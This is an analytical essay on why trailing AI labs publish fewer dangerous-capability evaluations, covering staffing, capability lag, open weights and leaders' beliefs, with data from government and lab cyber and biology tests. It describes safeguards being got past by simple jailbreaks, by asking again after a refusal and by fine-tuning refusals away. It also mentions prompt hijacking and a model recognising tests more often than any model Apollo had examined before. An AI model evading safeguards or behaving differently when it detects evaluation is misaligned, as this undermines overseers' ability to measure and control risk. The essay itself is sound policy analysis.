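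The number of safety staff who remain probably matters more than the loss of a safety leader, since leading labs can lose one too. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. A lab with dozens of evaluators can still finish the tests for its next model after such a departure, but a team of three may lose the only person who knows how to run one of them.

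xAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index fell from a D to an F between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, a period that includes Ba's departure. The timing is suggestive, but the fall has other possible causes. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents just after Grok's sexual images had caused a scandal, and xAI stopped answering its survey.

### Why rich companies have small teams

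Meta, Alibaba and xAI can afford to hire, so the size of their safety teams is at least partly a choice. SpaceX's takeover in February 2026 valued xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). If an evaluator costs $1 million a year, twenty would cost $20 million, less than 0.01% of that value. A valuation isn't cash, and xAI had almost no revenue, but $20 million would still have been small next to its costs, which were in the billions.

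xAI also hired plenty of people for other work. Siddiqui and colleagues mention hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's outputs. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for generating images and video. A company that could put 60 people on that tool could presumably have found more than three for preventing major harms, if it had made them a priority.

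On this view, having a small safety team leads to less testing and documentation, but something else led the company to keep the team small. Competition could be that cause, as in models where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. One former employee described xAI to The Verge as "stuck in the catch-up phase". A leader's belief that safety work is unnecessary or harmful would produce the same small team. We can't tell from headcount alone which cause is responsible, and listing team size as a separate explanation would count the same cause twice.

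A well-funded lab may still have a small safety staff because it can't quickly hire people with scarce expertise. Few people know both how to design a biological weapons evaluation and how to get the best performance out of a language model, and a new team needs time to build its tests. Hiring is even harder for a lab with a poor reputation, because the people it most needs may refuse to join at any ordinary salary. xAI's trouble keeping engineers shows that a high valuation doesn't guarantee a stable staff, even for work the company's owner cares about.

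This reply explains a temporary gap better than a lasting one. A lab that has just realised its models are dangerous may need a year to build a team, but Meta and Alibaba have been rich for much longer than that. Scarce expertise also doesn't prevent simpler steps, such as publishing the results of tests the lab has already run or naming someone who can halt a release. The staffing explanation is therefore most plausible for small or new labs, and for the harder evaluations. It might apply to Mistral and DeepSeek, but without headcounts for either there is little evidence that it does.

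### Signs of a real shortage

If a lab wants safety staff but cannot find them, its safety jobs should stay open for a long time despite competitive pay. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI advertised new safety jobs only after the scandal over Grok's images, which suggests that it had not been trying hard to fill such jobs before. At least one of the new jobs was to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, not to test for dangerous capabilities. The case for a staff shortage at xAI would be stronger if jobs for evaluators now stayed open for months despite good offers.

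An overworked team is also likely to publish late rather than never, because its members will usually finish a report once the launch is over. A lab that is racing may publish late too, but its delays should follow rivals' launches. Delays caused by understaffing should be longest when a lab releases several models close together or has just lost evaluators, whatever its rivals are doing. Understaffing does not easily explain a report that never appears from a lab with long gaps between its releases.

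Heavy use of outside testers would be another good sign. A lab short of specialists can hand much of the work to organisations such as METR, as long as it has a few people to arrange access to the model and deal with the findings. A lab that has few evaluators of its own and turns down outside help probably doesn't want the tests very much.

Finally, if small staffs explain the gap, testing should increase as a lab grows, because the fixed amount of work takes up a smaller share of its staff. Growing labs often also move closer to the frontier, which race models link to more safety work, so the most useful case is a lab that grows without catching up. xAI's record in 2025 is evidence against a shortage of resources. According to Observer, its merger with X that March valued the combined company at $113 billion, and that value more than doubled over the next eleven months, yet its safety team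 had two or three people for most of 2025. Meta's recent improvement doesn't fit the explanation well either. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it had long been large enough to pay for one.

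## Models judged too weak to be dangerous

A lab that can afford dangerous-capability evaluations may still consider them a waste of money if its best model is less capable than models already on sale. If this explanation is right, trailing labs test less because there is less to find, and they will test more once their models are capable enough to warrant it.

### The case for proportionate testing

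The heaviest safeguards in safety frameworks apply only to models at or near a capability threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with that rating as a precaution. It had released every earlier model, including GPT-5.2 in December 2025, without it.

Trailing labs could appeal to the same rule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 six months earlier without treating it as High, so, judging by overall capabilities, it would be odd to hold Z.ai, the weaker company, to a stricter standard.

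A related argument concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Someone planning a cyberattack will presumably use the best model they can get. If a stronger model is already on the market, another lab's weaker one gives them nothing new, and a detailed study of its abilities would not change anyone's decision. The lab might do more good by spending the money on preventing harms that even models far behind the frontier can cause, such as sexual imagery of minors.

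The comparison with leading labs supports lighter safeguards better than it supports skipping tests. OpenAI tested whether its models had reached a threshold long before any of them was High in cybersecurity. It reported such tests for o1, a 2024 model. Z.ai and the other three trailing labs without a safety framework have no stated threshold for their models to fall short of. A lab that believed its models were far from dangerous could publish a framework with almost no effect on its work, because it wouldn't have to act on it for a long time, so it would have less reason to stay silent than a lab that expected to reach the threshold within months.

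### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by how long ago the best closed models had the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

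That average describes the best open-weight model at any given time, and individual labs can be closer to the frontier or further behind. In Epoch's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. Meta's Muse Spark came out a day later and scored 155.1, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. The gap for open models may also be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that these benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. If so, trailing labs have a stronger case that their models are weak.

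The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government body, measured cyber capability more directly. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also tested them on simulated corporate networks. The best known of these, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

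AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which put it four months behind. On a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

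This lag suggests that trailing labs would reach the level at which OpenAI began to take precautions four to seven months after 5 February, between early June and early September 2026. GLM-5.2, which arrived near the start of that period, was a borderline case. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that OpenAI had treated as High, on AISI's short tasks, but on longer attacks it was still at the level of November 2025. V4-Pro came out in the spring and hadn't reached GPT-5.3-Codex on either kind of test, so DeepSeek could have said truthfully that it was below the level at which OpenAI took precautions in cybersecurity.

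The calculation covers only cybersecurity. AISI warns that its results can't be used to infer other capabilities, and CAISI's figures show why. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, they scored 91.4% and 92.9%. Most strong models now score close to the maximum on GPQA, so the test may hide real differences, and answering science questions is much easier than making a weapon. But a lab whose model scores this high can't use the model's weaker hacking skills to argue that it knows too little biology to be dangerous.

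### What outside testers found

DeepSeek's silence about dangerous capabilities was easier to defend in 2025, when its models were well behind American ones. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American models that year, and Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the best American model solved 20–80% more of the software and cyber tasks.

By July 2026 the trailing models were closer to the best ones, but still clearly weaker. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. The table combines results from their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and their separate reports.

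| Model | Progress through "The Last Ones" | ExploitBench score | Effect of safeguards during cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Occasional refusals, overcome by asking again |
| GLM-5.2 | Step 11 of 32 on average | 24% | No refusals in exploit development |
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 on average, completed once in 10 attempts | 32% | Did not prevent attacks or exploit development |
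| Strongest US models | Step 28.5 on average | 57% (Mythos Preview) | Testers switched off system-level safeguards |

Some evidence supports the view that trailing labs' models are too weak to be dangerous. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of long attack scenarios, though it often completed the early stages (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

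However, a model can be well behind the best and still be dangerous, because the existence of stronger models doesn't change what it can do. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run of a simulated attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder, since the simulation had no active defenders and a route to the goal had been built in.

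The public learned most of this from governments. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over a model. CAISI's assessment is dated three weeks after the model's release, too late to inform Z.ai's decision to publish the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing that model's weights, which shows that outside testers can finish in time to inform a release decision.

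### Knowing without testing

Skipping evaluations because a model is below a threshold is circular, since the lab needs the evaluations to know whether the model is below it. A low rank on a general leaderboard isn't enough evidence, because a model can be mediocre overall and unusually good at one dangerous task, especially if its developer has trained it on similar work.

A defender of trailing labs can reply that a rough answer is enough. A lab could run a few cheap public benchmarks and stop if the model does badly. Because it knows it is behind, it could also rely on a leading lab's earlier tests. If thorough testing found the leading lab's model safely below a threshold, a trailing lab's model with the same general abilities is probably below it too, and repeating the whole study would teach the trailing lab little.

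Cheap tests can help show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. AISI estimates that one run of GLM-5.2 through its simulated network costs about $46, so ten runs would cost less than $500. A model that fails on the easiest tasks, even after testers have made a serious effort to bring out its abilities, is unlikely to be good at hacking. But such low costs also make it harder to excuse publishing nothing. If a few hundred dollars of computing can rule out danger, a lab can't cite expense as a reason for skipping the tests, and once it has run them it can report the result in a paragraph.

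Low-effort tests are also least reliable when a model is close to a threshold, which is where they matter most. AISI says that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to each one. When a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had just lost track of a long task, which better software around the model might fix. Biology is even harder to test. CAISI's biology test measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. The test shows that GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer than American models were, but gives almost no evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

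A known lag has a different weakness, which is that the next model may not follow the pattern of past ones. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Yet its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months, by Z.ai's own measurements. On the release page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". If a lab can misjudge the abilities of a model it trained itself, a lag of a few months calculated from earlier models is a poor substitute for testing the new one.

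Z.ai was probably not completely surprised by GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the lab had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A lab that does this has an obvious reason to test for hacking ability, whatever its rank. A lab can best use its lag to justify testing less if it is at least a year behind, has done no special training in a dangerous field and can name a thoroughly tested model of similar ability. The argument is weak for a lab six months behind when the frontier has just moved sharply, as AISI found it did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

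### Why a weaker model can add more risk

The marginal-risk argument assumes that attackers can use the stronger models already on the market, but safeguards make that only partly true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading lab's model can do 80% of the tasks an attacker needs, but its safeguards block 95% of the requests. The attacker then succeeds with 4% of the tasks. A weaker model without safeguards that can do 30% of them gives the attacker more than seven times as much help. A new model's marginal risk therefore depends mainly on how it compares with the best model attackers can already use without effective safeguards, which may well be another trailing lab's.

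By that comparison, a lab can release a model below the frontier and still make attackers more capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each passed it within two months. CAISI's capability scores also understate how useful such models are to an ordinary attacker, because it tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. The argument from marginal risk is much better for a lab such as Mistral, if other open models can already do everything its own can.

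GLM-5.2 did have some safeguards. In CAISI's tests it refused most openly malicious requests, even when the testers used a published jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks, which did not state a harmful purpose. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, tested the next version. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Users can also modify an open model so that it never refuses.

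Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and estimates of GLM-5.3's strength vary. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Epoch AI's broader cyber index places GLM-5.3 lower, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from August, that is roughly the level of GPT-5.3-Codex. By either estimate, GLM-5.3 is at or above the level at which OpenAI began treating its own models as High.

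Even if a cheaper model adds no new ability, it can let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would allow about 45 times as many attempts. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

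Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help. The same lack of refusals that adds risk was useful there. A lab could reasonably conclude that the benefits of a release outweigh its dangers, but it would first need to know how dangerous the model was.

### Testing as the threshold approaches

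If trailing labs do less safety work because their models are weak, a lab should begin testing as its models approach a threshold, whatever its rank. Z.ai's behaviour in August fits that prediction better than any other case here. It had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but it published scores on three cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.3. It also held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners early access.

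Race models tie safety work to a lab's position, so they would explain why Z.ai did more testing if it had moved closer to the front. It isn't clear that Z.ai had done so. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks, and Epoch later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two methods differ, but neither suggests that the gap had closed much. Z.ai did more testing as its models became more capable, while its distance from the leaders stayed about the same.

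Z.ai may also have had commercial and political motives. High cyber scores are good advertising, and Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as the best model for finding vulnerabilities on CyberGym. It had also reported a CyberGym score for GLM-5 but none for the stronger GLM-5.2, so its reporting did not rise steadily with capability. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for open models at the time, which gave Z.ai a reason to look careful. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions ended after two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for lasting access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. The weak-model explanation can account for when Z.ai began to test, but not for why it did so little with a model it had itself called unexpectedly capable.

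In Z.ai's comparison, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 83.3% on CyberGym and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scores 78.5%, against 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Models with similar CyberGym scores can differ greatly at building attacks, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba can easily say that models at this level are too weak to be worth testing. If their next releases also come without cyber evaluations, weakness will not be a good explanation for the omission.

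Some trailing labs' models may already be capable enough to be dangerous in biology. Muse Spark, which met Meta's own threshold for biological and chemical risk before safeguards, scored 155 on Epoch's general index. GPT-5.2, which CAISI considers similar to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 154. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, and Meta's threshold may be stricter than others. But a lab whose model is this close in general ability to one with a reported biological risk has good reason to run its own biology evaluations. Z.ai's release page for the stronger GLM-5.3 reports none.

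## Releasing model weights openly

Most trailing labs have published the weights of at least some of their major models. A lab that does this gives up most of the control it would have if the model ran only on its own servers. That could make safety work less worthwhile to the lab. If so, it might test and document little even if it is in no hurry, has enough specialists and knows that its models are capable.

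### What safety work is worth to an open-weight developer

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, and ban people who misuse it. When someone finds a way around these safeguards, the company can fix the flaw for every user. People who download a model can leave out the filters and train the refusals away, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take back their copies. Money spent on safeguards therefore buys less protection when the weights are released openly.

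Safeguards can depend heavily on the developer hosting the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes three measures to reduce chemical and biological risk: training the model to refuse, setting up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring long-term behaviour for signs of dangerous users. The last two work only if Meta can see what users are doing.

Paying people to find flaws also helps an open-weight developer less. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and can then block it. A developer of open models can fix the flaw only in its next release. The Future of Life Institute found no public reward programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral or Alibaba.

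The commercial incentives differ too. A company that sells access to a closed model needs customers to trust its service, and a detailed system card can help build that trust. An open-weight developer benefits more from wide adoption, which restrictions and delays would slow. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, DeepSeek's licences let other companies host its models and sell access with no limit on revenue. Those companies would benefit from DeepSeek's safety work without paying for it. They also choose the filters and deal with users, so much of the practical responsibility for preventing misuse passes to them.

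These incentives explain weak safeguards better than they explain missing evaluations. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make a test of its abilities any less informative. If anything, the test matters more, because the model's abilities are then the main limit on the harm it can do.

An open-weight developer, however, has a reason to avoid such tests. If a closed lab finds that its model could help someone make a weapon, it can add safeguards and still release the model, as Meta did with Muse Spark. An open-weight developer has no safeguard that would reliably survive the release, so it would have to either withhold the weights or publish them knowing the result. It can avoid that choice by not running the test.

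### Openness as a form of safety

Developers of open models don't usually present openness as a way to do less for safety. In an August 2026 essay on AI policy, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that he has also argued against concentrating advanced AI among a few companies. If concentrated power is the main danger, publishing the weights is a safety measure, and dangerous-capability evaluations address a less important problem.

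Supporters of open weights also argue that openness lets outsiders test the models. They have a point, because outside testers of closed models work under tight restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, and both limited the number of queries. Testers also need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Anyone who downloads an open model can test it for as long as they like, remove its refusals and publish what they find. Much of the public evidence on the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro comes from outside testers.

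But outsiders usually start testing after the weights are public, too late to affect the decision to release them. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5, and the institute found no public mention of any for the DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral models it graded. Outsiders also choose which models to test, so less popular ones may get little attention. The argument would be stronger if developers gave outsiders the model before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

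### Why an open release calls for more testing

Nobody can recall published weights, so one could argue that an open-weight developer should test more before release than a closed one, not less. Suppose someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch. A company that hosts the model could restrict it that day, so attackers would have had one month to use it. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using the model until something better replaces it, perhaps two years after launch. Finding the problem before launch would therefore prevent 24 times as much exposure for the open model as for the hosted one.

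This argument is about the value of testing to everyone, while the argument from incentives is about its value to the developer, so both can be right. Most of the harm from a misused open model would fall on people with no connection to the lab, so an open release can make testing more important to the public without making it more profitable for the lab. A lab that expects to pay for the harm, or cares about it anyway, should test more.

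### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tested an open release thoroughly in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing an open model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it. In the main study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that developers had usually estimated the dangers of open models from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which doesn't show what the model could do once someone had removed the refusals.

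Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The training had three parts:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not suffer.
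- **Biology.** They trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser.

One biology test shows why it matters to test a modified version of a model as well as the version planned for release. The test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the experts.

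The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI and found it about level with o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

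OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss was also below that threshold, and OpenAI released the weights.

The study probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because the training data were limited and the software around the model was simple. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what those could do in the worst case. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because each new release might add little to the one before it, but a series of them could reach a dangerous level.

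OpenAI is a leading lab, so its study doesn't show that a trailing lab could do the same. It used the training system it had built for its reasoning models, specialist data from earlier projects and a stronger model for comparison. It also sells access to closed models, so it could have delayed or cancelled gpt-oss without losing its main product, whereas for DeepSeek or Z.ai the open model is the main product.

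A cheaper version of this test might still be useful. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, and removing the refusals needed little adjustment. A lab that can train its own reasoning model already has most of the equipment to remove refusals. It could then run public benchmarks on the modified model, though it would still need specialists to interpret the biology results.

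### Open and closed models across the nine companies

If open weights discourage testing, companies that publish the weights of their best models should do worst on risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's grades fit that prediction fairly well:

| Company | Model graded | Weights | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | C+ |
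| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Closed | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | F |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | F |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Open | F |

All three companies with an open flagship model got an F for risk assessment, compared with one of the six with a closed one. The index does penalize companies for publishing weights without protection against tampering, but that penalty counts toward the current harms grade, not the risk assessment grade. However, all three are also trailing labs, so other causes that affect trailing labs could produce the same pattern.

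Alibaba is the hardest case for this explanation. It publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen 3.5 Max. It can filter requests to that model, monitor its users and withdraw it, just as OpenAI can with GPT-5.5, but Alibaba has reported no dangerous-capability evaluations for the model. Habits from its open releases might carry over to the closed model, but that is a much weaker claim than that open weights make safety work pointless.

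xAI is another exception. It released the weights of Grok 1, but its current models are closed, and it still has one of the three failing overall grades. Closed weights give a lab more reason to invest in safeguards, but they don't ensure that it does so.

Publishing some weights doesn't prevent good testing. OpenAI and Google both release smaller open models alongside their closed ones, and they share the top grade for risk assessment with Anthropic, which releases none. The incentives that come with open release probably matter most when the open model is the company's main product.

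### Meta's move away from open weights

Meta changed its release policy twice in about 16 months, which allows a comparison within one company. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, had open weights. Muse Spark replaced them on 8 April 2026, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) confirms that it was proprietary. The fine-tuning section of the Future of Life Institute's index also lists Muse Spark's weights as protected, though a privacy table in the same index appears to list them as available.

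Meta published far more about the safety of Muse Spark, its closed model, than about Llama 4, an open one. It issued no technical report for Llama 4, but its 158-page report on Muse Spark covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without refusals and included some unflattering results. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

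The report is dated 28 April, after the model's release. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released the model the week before. The delay also fits the race explanation.

After this change, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index, but its overall grade rose only from a D to a D+, and it gained places partly because competitors, including xAI, fell.

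Closing the weights was also only one of several changes at Meta. Llama 4 had damaged the company's reputation. Williams reports that Meta tuned special versions to do well on benchmarks and then released different ones, as its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later acknowledged. In June 2025 Zuckerberg began to reorganise the company's AI work. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI to hire that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. A detailed safety report may have been a way for the new leaders to regain trust.

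Meta's model had also become much more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of 14 on its index of general ability and Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the closed model, a score of 57. Meta therefore had more to test for, whether or not it released the weights. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Any of these changes could have produced a longer report, so the move from Llama 4 to Muse Spark is weak evidence that closing the weights was the cause.

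### Meta's return to open weights

Meta's return to open weights may be more informative, because by then the company had a new safety team and a detailed report. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled the model from its larger Muse models, meaning it trained Glimmer to imitate them. If open weights were the main reason for thin documentation, we would expect Meta to publish much less about Glimmer than about Muse Spark.

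A shorter report on Glimmer would be hard to interpret, though. Artificial Analysis scored the model 35, well below Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta could reasonably have decided that a weaker model needed less testing.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, is a much better test. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and had additional safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta could not easily say that this model was too weak to examine, because it had judged the original Muse Spark to be high risk before safeguards. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the additional training would not stop a determined user from removing the model's refusals.

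Meta might argue that the release adds little risk beyond that of existing open models. In April it had tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on difficult steps in making or using chemical and biological weapons. One of the open models scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological steps, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two were level on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored higher on the chemical steps, 66.7 to 53.3. These results give the argument some support, though Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on such comparisons alone.

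Meta still treats openness as a risk for its strongest models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg's August letter gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. This complicates the comparison, because the board could demand more testing even if open weights made Meta itself less interested in it.

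News reports of the two open releases don't show whether Meta published safety evaluations comparable to those for Muse Spark. The most useful document would be a report on Muse Spark Open covering the same risks and including tests after malicious fine-tuning. If Meta has produced one, open weights don't prevent a trailing lab from testing thoroughly when it has enough money and staff. If Meta has published only benchmark scores and a description of the extra safety training, the case that openness discourages testing is considerably stronger, because the company, its leaders and the underlying model are nearly the same as in the closed release.

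## What founders and chief executives believe about risk

A chief executive's beliefs could affect what a lab tests. Zuckerberg, for example, believes that safety depends on a balance of power. Some leaders think the dangers covered by safety frameworks are remote or exaggerated, and they control the budget for testing. If their beliefs are the main cause of the safety gap, a trailing lab should start testing when its leaders change their minds or new ones take over, even if it is no closer to the frontier and has no more staff.

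### Three separate beliefs

At least three of a leader's beliefs affect whether a lab tests its models: how likely a catastrophe is, whether today's tests and safeguards would reduce the danger, and what "safety" means. People who discuss a leader's "views on risk" usually mean the first. Leaders may use "safety" to mean preventing biological weapons, political manipulation, job losses or a rival's monopoly.

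A chief executive who is less worried about catastrophe can have more reason to test, if she thinks tests would remove more of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks her lab's tests would remove only a hundredth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. Another puts the chance at 2% but thinks tests would remove a quarter of it, or 0.5 points.

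The more worried executive might expect so little from testing because she thinks most of the danger comes from other labs' models. She might also think the tests are poor, as do some people who take extreme risks seriously. One expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought even the leading labs define dangerous capabilities too narrowly. Another criticism was that studying a model's internal workings is inadequate as a main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention".

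### What the leaders have said

The Future of Life Institute collected leaders' public statements for its AI Safety Index. Some of them appear here beside each lab's grade for risk assessment:

| Leader | Lab | View of catastrophe | Danger emphasised | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | About a 25% chance (2026) | Misuse and AI autonomy that threaten millions of lives (2025) | C+ |
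| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Deception by AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk (2024) | The strongest AI in untrustworthy hands (2024) | D+ |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" (2024) | AI that "could kill us all" (2026) | D- |
| Zhang Peng | Z.ai | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now (2025) | Superintelligence that nobody can control (2025) | F |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Does not discuss it in public | None stated | F |
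| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Warnings are often "distraction tactics" (2026) | AI's influence on how people think and vote (2026) | F |

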